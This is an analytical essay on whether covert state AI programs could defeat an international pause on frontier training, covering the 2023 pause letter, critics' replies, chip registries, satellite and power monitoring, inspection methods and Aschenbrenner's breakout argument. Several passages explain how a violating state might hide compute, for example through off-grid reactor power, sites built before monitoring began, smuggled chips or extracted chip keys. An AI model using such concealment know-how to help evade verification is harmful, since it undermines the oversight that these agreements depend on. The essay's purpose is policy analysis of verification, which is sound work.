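# The argument that secret national AI programs would defeat a pause

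## What the pause proposals asked for and how critics answered

An AI pause is an agreed or imposed stop to training AI systems beyond a stated level. Its proponents want more time because they think developers are building powerful systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. Some ask for a pause of a few months, while others ask for a halt with no set end date, lasting until researchers can show that stronger systems are safe.

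Opponents of a pause have given many reasons, including the delay to useful products and the clumsiness of regulators. Another is that a government could sign an agreement and go on training AI in secret. The other signatories might never find out, or might find out and be unable to stop it. In either case, the pause would hold back only the countries that kept it. These critics fear a covert program, meaning AI development that a state secretly runs or shelters in breach of a pause. The argument is much stronger against some pauses than against others.

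### The letter of March 2023

The dispute took its present shape with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Staff at the Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote it after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue. During the six months, the labs were to write shared safety rules with outside experts, while lawmakers were to set up regulators and begin tracking large pools of computing power.

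The letter called for a "verifiable" pause, meaning one in which each party could check that the others were keeping the agreement. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter did not explain how such checks would work. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave part of the answer. It said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model will be, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It also responded to the worry about foreign rivals, saying that very few organizations could train at this level and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up.

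That last reply works only for a short pause, and advocates soon asked for longer ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought six months was far too short. No leading lab paused, and when the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. By 2025 the Institute was collecting signatures, eventually more than 134,000, for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public supported it, which would give a rival who ignored the ban years to catch up.

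### What training a frontier model takes

Much of the argument about secrecy concerns physical things. A model such as GPT-4 is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Each step is simple arithmetic, but training takes so much of it that developers use thousands of specialized chips, wired together in data centers, for weeks or months. People in the field use "compute" to mean both this work and the chips that do it.

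A developer needs chips, electricity, data and skilled staff. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), a survey of reactions to the letter, Zvi Mowshowitz thought training was the most promising place to set a limit because it is slow, expensive and requires a great deal of specialized equipment, whereas almost any rogue group can build on a finished model. The electricity is also hard to overlook. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* describes a planned American campus that will use as much energy each day as New Orleans and need at least three new fossil-fuel power plants. Data and staff leave less of a trace, since a data set fits on racks of disks and a state can have its engineers work at a closed site.

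John Villasenor, in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, called data and computing power readily accessible and thought violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) took the other side. It proposed banning the training of general systems that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations or have more than a trillion parameters, unless developers could guarantee safety. To catch violators, it proposed chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections of data centers and chip factories, and rewards for whistleblowers. But the group conceded that training costs keep falling, and that one day a few thousand dollars, perhaps even consumer hardware, might be enough to train a dangerous system. If so, checks that rely on the large amount of equipment needed for training will eventually stop working.

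### The first replies

The letter came up in Congress within a month. On 19 April, the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held the *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told the three witnesses that he thought a pause was riskier than continuing, because America's near-peer competitors would leap ahead. He asked whether anyone could expect those competitors to pause, and what would happen if the United States slowed down and they did not.

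Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, said a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to broker. He also thought an enforceable pause would be very difficult, and he was unsure the United States would know how to use the time.

In his opening statement, Matheny warned that AI lacks the "conventional intelligence signatures" that would let an observer tell benign from malicious use, which supports the worry about covert programs. But he also recommended that Washington make companies report large computing clusters and training runs, license chips that it could throttle remotely, gather far more intelligence on foreign AI projects, and invest in controls inside chips that would block the training of large models without safeguards. Most of these measures would be useful in a verification system.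 Matheny offered them as ways to protect American security, and he classed the controls inside chips among his "moonshots", so they hardly contradict his answer. Still, "close to impossible" is best read as a judgment on the tools and politics of 2023. He also said the strongest argument for a pause was that American labs needed to improve their cybersecurity so that rivals could not steal their models.

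The other two witnesses worried more about America losing its lead in AI. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from an advantage ceded to the adversary. Josh Lospinoso, head of the security firm Shift5, called a pause impracticable and said that adversaries would keep developing AI while America gave up its leadership on ethics and norms. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had already opposed the six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Schmidt also thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, and he wanted everyone to meet quickly to discuss guardrails.

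Mowshowitz reported that the economist Tyler Cowen gave similar warnings about China. He also reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner worried mainly that it was too early to sound the alarm. A year later, Aschenbrenner argued at length that a treaty would break down.

In June, Thierer (2023) argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market think tank R Street, that global controls on AI were unwise and unlikely to work, partly because governments could evade them in secret. R Street wrote in its key points for the study that no major power will "preemptively tie its hands" while adversaries are looking, "overtly or covertly", to advance. Thierer argued that published AI budgets are only official statements, and that nobody can know exactly what governments, including the American government, spend on covert projects. He added that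 no surveillance scheme could reach every place where risky research might happen. He also pointed to earlier treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and at once began to develop them in secret on a massive scale, and more than 30 countries refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. Inspectors found in early 2023 that about 2.5 tons of uranium had gone missing in Libya, and Thierer asked how anyone could control algorithms if physical material is that hard to control. He also argued that a country that froze its own capabilities would expose itself to hostile states that did not.

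These grounds vary in quality. A government can be unsure of a rival's exact spending and still know about a data center that draws as much power as a city. The countries that stayed out of the landmine treaty did so openly, so they are not examples of cheating. The comparison with uranium assumes that a pause would have to control code, but the Institute wanted to limit large training runs, which Thierer acknowledged need hardware. The Soviet weapons program is the precedent that should worry supporters of a treaty, because a great power signed one and then violated it on a large scale.

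### Four claims in one objection

These critics often switched between four distinct claims within a sentence or two: rivals would not agree to a pause, nobody could see them cheating, nobody could stop them, and whoever complied would bear the loss.

| | Rivals will not agree | Cheating cannot be seen | Cheating cannot be stopped | Those who comply lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Raised as a question | No | No | Yes |
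| Matheny | Very difficult to broker | Close to impossible to verify | Very difficult to enforce | Only hinted |
| Sankar | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lospinoso | Implied: they would carry on | No | No | Yes |
| Schmidt | No | No | No | Yes |
| Thierer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these critics expected China to continue developing AI openly, either because nobody would have asked it to stop or because it would have refused. They were not discussing secret programs, so the two middle columns are nearly empty.

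The prediction that a state would openly refuse to sign also conflicts with the prediction that it would sign and cheat in secret. A state that refuses has no need to hide its program, and if every important rival refuses, there is no agreement to cheat on. A critic who relies on covert programs therefore has to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the rival signed. The dispute is then about intelligence work and engineering rather than diplomacy.

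Detecting a violation is also different from stopping it. Thierer mentions North Korea, which left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty in 2003 and has since drawn nine major sanctions resolutions from the UN Security Council. Other countries knew about its nuclear program, but it continued. A pause could fail in the same way even if verification worked perfectly, so evidence that a violator would be hard to punish does not show that it could hide.

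The claim about loss depends on the other claims. Those who comply lose only if somebody else keeps training, and they lose badly only if that rival gets far enough ahead before anyone reacts. A small breach that inspectors catch within a month may do them almost no harm, but one that runs unseen for two years could do them great harm in a field moving this fast. Sankar, Lospinoso and Schmidt did not address the size or timing of a breach, and did not need to, because they pictured a rival that never stopped.

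### Unilateral and mutual pauses

These critics pictured a unilateral pause, in which one country or its companies stop while others continue. Rounds described this explicitly when he asked about slowing down in America while "the rest of the world continues on". In a mutual pause, all the leading countries stop, each on condition that the others comply. If China kept training, it would be breaking its promise, and the others could resume. China makes no such promise in a unilateral American pause, so the United States would have no agreement under which to object. "China will pull ahead" is therefore a complete objection to a unilateral pause, at least for anyone who thinks the lead matters. To object to a mutual pause, the critic must also show that China would refuse to join, or would cheat and get away with it.

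Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks critics keep missing that pause supporters want an international agreement. His *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) is an imaginary argument in which a supporter proposes a mutually enforceable agreement with China, and an opponent replies each time that America would be a fool to stop alone. The opponent is an unnamed caricature, though Schmidt's 2023 remark resembles his replies. Alexander also cites real supporters of a pause. PauseAI says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty". Yudkowsky writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. The AI researcher David Krueger sets out a sequence in which company leaders, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world agree to stop, with no step at which America stops alone. Alexander's imaginary supporter admits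 that China might refuse, or might agree and then secretly defect, and wants to debate those worries, but cannot get the opponent to raise them.

Alexander goes a little too far when he writes that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal opens with the sentence "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now" and singles out the United States and California. The next paragraph explains that no country will give up its competitive advantage for long unless others do the same, "which is why" a global pause is the real aim, so Alexander is right about the group's main goal. Some campaigners also defend a unilateral pause on its merits, arguing that rivals who copy American research would have less to copy.

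The 2023 letter had the same ambiguity. It called for a mutual pause among "all key actors", but Mowshowitz estimated that at most four organizations could train anything beyond GPT-4 within the six months, and the ones he discussed, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were Western. In practice, the pause would have stopped a few Western labs and left Chinese ones free to close the gap, so Schmidt and the witnesses had some reason to interpret the letter as they did.

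On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the building of AI data centers in the United States. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* called this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht called such a pause bad policy and worse politics. He argued that campaigners may ask for a mutual pause, but Congress would enact a unilateral one, because the coalition that could pass a pause is angry about AI at home and has no need of a treaty with China. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026) answers that the national security establishment would fight a unilateral pause, and that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht replied that this would require officials strong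 enough to hold up a popular bill for months or years of negotiation, yet too weak or too uninterested to kill it.

Leicht has a point about how narrow that path is. But the bill differs somewhat from the case he fears, because it would also ban the export of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable safety laws, so rivals could not simply carry on as before. Sanders's office cited the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had said they would support a pause or a slowdown if other countries joined in. Leicht's worry is about what Congress would do with a campaign for a mutual pause, and it gives no reason to think a covert program would defeat such a pause once it was in force.

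## Whether a secret state program could be seen

Writing for Brookings, Villasenor argues that only a whistleblower could expose a violation. His argument depends on a contrast with nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges are hard to get and work with, and they have few other uses, so an inspector who finds them has reason to ask why they are there. Data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses, so finding a hall full of chips would not show an inspector that anyone had violated the pause.

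But he was writing about a moratorium inside the United States, and much of his case depends on that setting. He thought the federal government would not raid companies as it did during Prohibition, and that it lacked the staff and technical means to check on everyone. It would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, with no easy way to identify them all. A treaty has fewer parties to watch, and their rivals already have spy satellites and agents. But a government with something to hide can classify the site, supply its own power and jail anyone who talks. His point about lawful uses still applies fully to a treaty.

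Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, predicted in 2023 that it would drive research underground. She expected illegal labs in the pausing countries to train their systems remotely, on hardware in countries that had not paused. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and argue that AI leaves nothing to inspect. They write that in one day the same model can do legal work, write scam emails and assist with protein design, "with no inspectable change in inventory".

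They are right about how people use a finished model, but a pause would limit training, which ties up a lot of hardware. Their article also lists chips, chip-making tools and advanced packaging as chokepoints that Washington should deny to China, and a government that can withhold these things can usually count them too. The foreign hardware Belrose describes is a serious problem for any pause that leaves out countries with large data centers. If those countries join, each has to account for the machines on its own soil, no matter who rents them.

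### Chips

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says chips are worth watching because they are physical objects that a government can control, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that ASML alone builds the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, that TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. They think a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

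*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. Each country would declare its AI data centers and count the chips in them. Inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of those chips is there, cameras would guard against removals, and a registry would record each sale or move. New chips would enter the registry at the plants that fabricate them, of which there are fewer than 20. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible now, if governments let the inspectors in.

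Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to check a chip's location remotely. The chip exchanges signals with servers in known places, and the delay shows roughly where it is. Each chip would sign its messages with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another machine pose as that chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state, and they expect secure replacements to take at least two years.

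The weak point is the existing stock of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Most of those chips may be in small companies' ordinary data centers, but a million is a very high limit, and production figures alone cannot lower it.

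Smuggling makes a secret program harder to detect. The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, but Grunewald, in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably supply almost half of China's AI compute. One of his examples is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents chips to Chinese firms and reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips from Nvidia between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia now says that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if both are telling the truth, Nvidia's audit at first missed more than a third of Megaspeed's chips.

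Outsiders have used ordinary records to spot suspicious shipments. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

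Dodge and Hochberg cite similar cases, including a fraud prosecution in Singapore, to argue that nobody could enforce AI arms control. The cases show that export paperwork does a poor job of stopping chips from being diverted. They are weaker evidence about a system that counts chips at the factory and again at their destination, because nobody has tried one. But mismatched customs records show only that chips have moved, not where they went, and chips that disappear before a treaty takes effect could supply a covert program afterwards.

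### Buildings and electricity

Monitors who lose track of the chips can still look for the site. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on researcher Joshua Clymer's test of a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers commonly use as a unit of computing power. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building, but a 1 MW site can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

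Epoch AI has used satellite images, building permits and company documents to catalog large data centers, and so far it has located the sites of 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. That share is modest given that nobody was trying to hide the data centers, but Epoch AI is a small group that looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Intelligence agencies can presumably locate a good deal more, though they do not publish how much.

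Detection is less certain when a state deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find it difficult to hide 100,000 H100s, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They admit that their 10 MW figure comes from a single study and that little research exists on concealment. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that monitors would be much more likely to spot the construction of an underwater data center than its operation. The same is probably true on land, where a large project means months of earthworks and deliveries. A site that a state finished before monitoring began would therefore be harder to detect.

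Electricity use is another clue, because a data center draws a steady load day and night while most commercial buildings do not. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, so a steady load is a reason to investigate a site but not proof that it is an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. A 0.1 MW data center is hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary business customers. The larger problem is that monitors need the utility's records, which a government breaking a treaty can withhold or falsify. The government can also power the data center without using the public grid.

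A secret state cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 70 MW for the chips alone and 150 MW with supporting equipment, according to Teague and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb gives 100 MW. Large naval reactors could supply a middle figure of 130 MW, so a country that builds nuclear ships could power the cluster without using the grid. Nearly all of that power would leave the site as heat, which might be visible in infrared images.

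If chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, computing that now needs 130 MW will need about 32 MW after three years and 12 MW after five. A 12 MW site is close to the size at which Clymer's program began to fail. But a state that keeps its old chips still has to hide 130 MW, and the newer chips it would need to save power are the ones that a registry can follow from the factory.

### Inside a known data center

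Inspectors who find a data center still may not know what its chips are doing, and here Dodge and Hochberg's complaint has more force. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to check whether owners are honest about their declared machines. The main idea is to account for the chips' available hours. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The owner declares what the chips did in those hours, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. Sensors on the power supply, or taps on the cables between chips, can help reveal work that the owner left out. The owner passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

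Scher and Thiergart favor a cruder method that requires less trust. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions send out very little. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The data center could still serve customers, but its chips could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the owner's code.

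Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers develop them much further. A strict halt is easier to check than a pause that lets data centers keep running, because inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without any of this equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when other checks leave doubts.

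### People

Villasenor's exception for whistleblowers is a large one, because a frontier training project needs engineers, technicians, builders and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work as three largely separate ways of catching a violation. Each can reveal a hidden site as well as forbidden work at a known one, and none needs new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a similar case for stationing inspectors in labs and data centers, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. It compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without the air-traffic controller noticing.

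The airport comparison fits a site that inspectors know about. A secret site has no inspectors, and the state can choose staff for their loyalty and watch their families. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear, since it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small site needs fewer people, and a large one may also need fewer if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

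### How a halt makes hiding easier

These methods all work best against big projects. How big a covert program has to be depends partly on its algorithms, which affect how much compute it needs to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed each year to about a sixth of what it was the year before.

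This does not help a secret program much in a race, because its rivals also have the better algorithms and are buying more chips, so it has to keep growing to keep up. Under a halt, however, the forbidden level of capability stays fixed while the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. The table applies both rates to the 130 MW cluster, assuming the violator can obtain the newest chips.

| Years into the halt | Power for the same computing (chips improve 1.6-fold a year) | Power for the same capability (algorithms also improve sixfold a year) |
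|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 81 MW | 14 MW |
| 2 | 51 MW | 1.4 MW |
| 3 | 32 MW | 0.15 MW |

The last column is close to a worst case, because the sixfold rate comes from a booming industry that tests its ideas on enormous clusters, and a halt would presumably slow that work. But even a much lower rate would bring the cluster below 10 MW within a few years. Better algorithms are also harder to track than better chips, because there are no physical shipments to count.

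Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 in about a month, and 10,000 in under ten months. A violator willing to wait that long could therefore train a model of that class at a site near the limit of what Clymer's program could detect.

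Kaplan's figure also bears on where a treaty should set its limit. Four proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten would ban training runs above ceilings ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models would have been legal under a ceiling of 10^27. A ceiling of 10^24 would have banned far more, but the proposal with that ceiling would also require monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and satellites will not find a cluster that small. Enforcing a limit that low depends almost entirely on having tracked the chips from the start.

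Belrose expected a pause to become harder to enforce as hardware got cheaper and smaller, and Baker and colleagues largely agree. They think verification probably cannot hold a fixed limit on compute or capability indefinitely, but it can give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. If governments need longer, Baker and colleagues suggest restricting the manufacture and purchase of AI hardware, and perhaps the expensive experiments behind better algorithms. Inspectors could look for the largest experiments the way they look for training runs. They would have to rely mostly on informants, interviews and spies to find research that needs only a few chips.

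## Aschenbrenner's argument that a treaty would break down

The more a state could gain from a covert program, the more likely inspectors must be to catch it. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the gain would be so large and come so quickly that governments could not trust each other to keep an agreement. He was an early member of the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay urging the United States to win the race to superintelligence.

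His case against a treaty takes up one paragraph and a footnote. It has six steps:

1. Superintelligence would give its holder a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.
2. AI systems that do AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability, so a lead of a few months might be enough.
3. Any government alert enough to fear superintelligence would also see what it could win with it.
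4. Each government would therefore be tempted to break a treaty, and would fear that the others were about to.
5. A treaty-breaker could reach the decisive advantage before anyone else responded. Aschenbrenner calls this dash "breakout" and thinks it is "too easy".
6. So arms control would be extremely unstable if the race is close, at least in the early period around superintelligence.

He supports the claim about decisive advantage with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons and sensors that were 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war just as lopsided, because billions of automated scientists would get through decades of military research in that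 time. He expects that the leading side could disarm even a nuclear power by finding its submarines, sending tiny drones to sabotage its missiles and building far better missile defenses.

Supporters of a pause often hope that governments will agree to one once they are frightened enough. Aschenbrenner's third step responds directly to this hope, since he expects governments to become fearful and ambitious at the same time. He also asks how the climate treaties have gone, given that climate seems a much easier problem. That comparison is weak because countries mostly miss their climate targets openly and gain no power over their neighbors by doing so.

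Aschenbrenner says very little about monitoring. He assumes a state could start its program in secret, and his case against a treaty does not discuss satellites, chip registries or inspectors. His argument is about incentives and speed, so evidence that large data centers are hard to hide does not refute it. He could reply that governments would risk getting caught, or that other governments would find out too late.

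### Stable and unstable disarmament

The most careful part of his case is the footnote on why some arms agreements last. *Situational Awareness* argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons. Either could still have destroyed a rival that secretly built more. Gray (1989) made a similar point in *An Approach to Naval Arms Control*, although he thought arms control was "modestly unhelpful" overall. He judged that an arsenal of 12,000 to 13,000 warheads, about what America then had, should be "quite fault-tolerant". A hidden stock of 500 warheads would have added about 4% to an arsenal of that size.

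In a world with no nuclear weapons, the same 500 would give their owner a monopoly. Aschenbrenner concludes that disarmament is unstable at very low levels of arms and when technology is changing fast, because in either case a secret "crash program" could outmatch everyone else. He argues that this applies to AI if "mere months of lead" would be decisive.

A pause could differ from a world without nuclear weapons, however. If every country stops at about the same level and keeps its data centers and engineers, a country that cheats starts level with the others and can use only the hardware it has hidden. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be about half a percent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. Once the others found out, they could restart with nearly all the remaining chips, so the cheat would have to win before it was discovered. But idle data centers would also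 let any country break out of the pause quickly. Dismantling them would slow a cheat down while leaving the others with little to restart.

### The naval treaties

For historical support, Aschenbrenner links to a 1987 article in *The Washington Quarterly* and names two of its cases, the arms limits that followed the First World War and the Washington Naval Treaty. He writes that disarmament under similarly fast-changing conditions "destabilized, rather than stabilized". The article appeared during the Cold War debate over arms control, when political scientists often cited the naval treaties as a warning against trusting dictatorships.

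In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty, which limited their battleships and ended some very large building programs. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes Japan's plan for eight battleships and eight armored cruisers, all less than eight years old. The history blog Naval Gazing (2018) reports "extensive cheating by the Japanese" but judges that the treaty stopped an arms race and benefited every signatory. Japan got more tonnage than it could have afforded in an open race. The navies shifted some of their rivalry to cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number.

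The naval treaty system collapsed because Japan left it openly. On 15 January 1936, Japan's delegates walked out of a naval conference in London. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan had signaled for months that it would no longer accept the limits. American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were confident of winning any building race that followed. The National Interest's *A New Washington Naval Conference* argues that the militarists' triumph in the 1930s is no reason to call the naval agreements a failure.

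The naval case supports only part of Aschenbrenner's argument. It shows that a signatory will cheat, and that an agreement may not outlast a change of government. But Japan's cheating did not let it surprise the other signatories with a superior fleet, largely because battleships take years to build. Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles are a better precedent for him. The treaty banned Germany from having tanks and military aircraft, and in the 1920s Germany secretly trained tank crews and pilots in the Soviet Union. But Britain and France knew about many of the violations and did not stop them, so the agreement failed mainly because of their weak response.

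### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows how the size of the prize affects the odds that inspectors need. Let *d* be the chance that the others catch a violator in time to stop it from winning. Let *G* be what the violator gains if they fail, and *L* the penalty it suffers if they succeed. Compared with keeping the treaty, cheating pays when

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*.

Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain equals the penalty, *d* must exceed 0.5 to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, *d* must exceed 0.9, and if it is 99 times the penalty, 0.99. Aschenbrenner in effect claims that *G* is enormous. Distrust makes *G* larger still, because a state that wins in secret also escapes the danger that another state will win.

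Several detection methods together can reach a 90% chance of detection. Three independent methods that each had a 60% chance of catching the violator in time would have a combined chance of about 94%. In practice they would not be fully independent, since a state that is good at fooling satellites is probably also good at silencing staff. Governments could also raise *L* by threatening heavier penalties, though a violator that expects to win may not believe the threat.

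The words "in time" matter as much as the odds. A halt holds only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Suppose a covert program needs 12 months to reach a decisive advantage. Spies and inspectors take five months to be sure of what they have found, and governments take another four to agree on a response and carry it out, which leaves three months to spare. If the program needs only six months, the same response comes three months too late. Even if detection took half as long, detection and response would together take six and a half months, which is still too slow.

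Breakout time depends partly on when the pause begins. Aschenbrenner has in mind a treaty signed late in a close race, when the leading systems can almost do AI research by themselves and a country that cheats has little work left. If the pause starts earlier, a cheating country has more left to do. If it also has to build a data center, that can add months during which satellites might spot the site. His argument is therefore partly a reason to stop sooner. But better algorithms would reduce the remaining work with every year of the pause, so the added safety from starting early would not last indefinitely.

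### The lead he would build instead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to get well ahead and then use the lead, instead of relying on a treaty. He explains how in the essay's next chapter, *IV. The Project*, where he predicts that some form of government AI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. Dubach calls this a plan for nationalization, but Aschenbrenner writes that it need not be literal nationalization. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the AI labs, the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, with extreme vetting and constant monitoring. He thinks that without that security, China would steal the algorithms or the finished model.

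Aschenbrenner hopes America will have a lead of about two years. It could then use part of that lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that it could still control its systems. With a lead of only two months, he writes, there would be "no margin at all for safety". Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China and other rivals a deal. They would accept safety rules and give up building their own superintelligence, and in return they would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that America would not interfere in their affairs.

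Aschenbrenner wants a treaty after the race, backed by American power. That treaty, too, would need a way to find covert programs, and it would depend on an American promise that would be hard to believe. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it difficult to imagine anything America could do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. If China saw the same problem, it would have little reason to wait for the offer. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, including by attacking a rival's computing clusters before its lead becomes permanent.

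It is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state project. In December 2026 the strongest public models still come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no national project has absorbed those companies. His record on China is mixed. He warned readers not to dismiss China as a competitor, and the best downloadable models are now Chinese, though they are some months behind the leading American models. He also thought China had a reasonable chance of making AI chips on a large scale within a few years. But Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad supply almost half of China's AI compute, which would mean that China still depends heavily on foreign hardware.

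American labs have stronger models they have not released, so their lead may be longer than it looks. Still, a lead of some months is far short of two years. Unless it grows a great deal, Aschenbrenner's plan would leave America in the close race he considers most dangerous.

### Would the prize be worth taking?

The whole argument depends on how much a state would gain by winning the race. Delaney doubts that even superintelligence could easily defeat nuclear deterrence, at least early on. A government can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, which blocks disabling cyberattacks. Miniature drones might jam many missile launchers but probably not all of them, and dozens of surviving warheads could still destroy cities. If Delaney is right, a state that secretly won the race could become richer and stronger than its rivals without being able to overpower them. *G* would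 then be smaller, and a modest chance of being caught might be enough to deter cheating.

Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal, so both men are speculating. A government also decides whether to cheat based on what it believes. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. Leaders who believed this might break a treaty to win a decisive advantage, even if superintelligence would not provide one.

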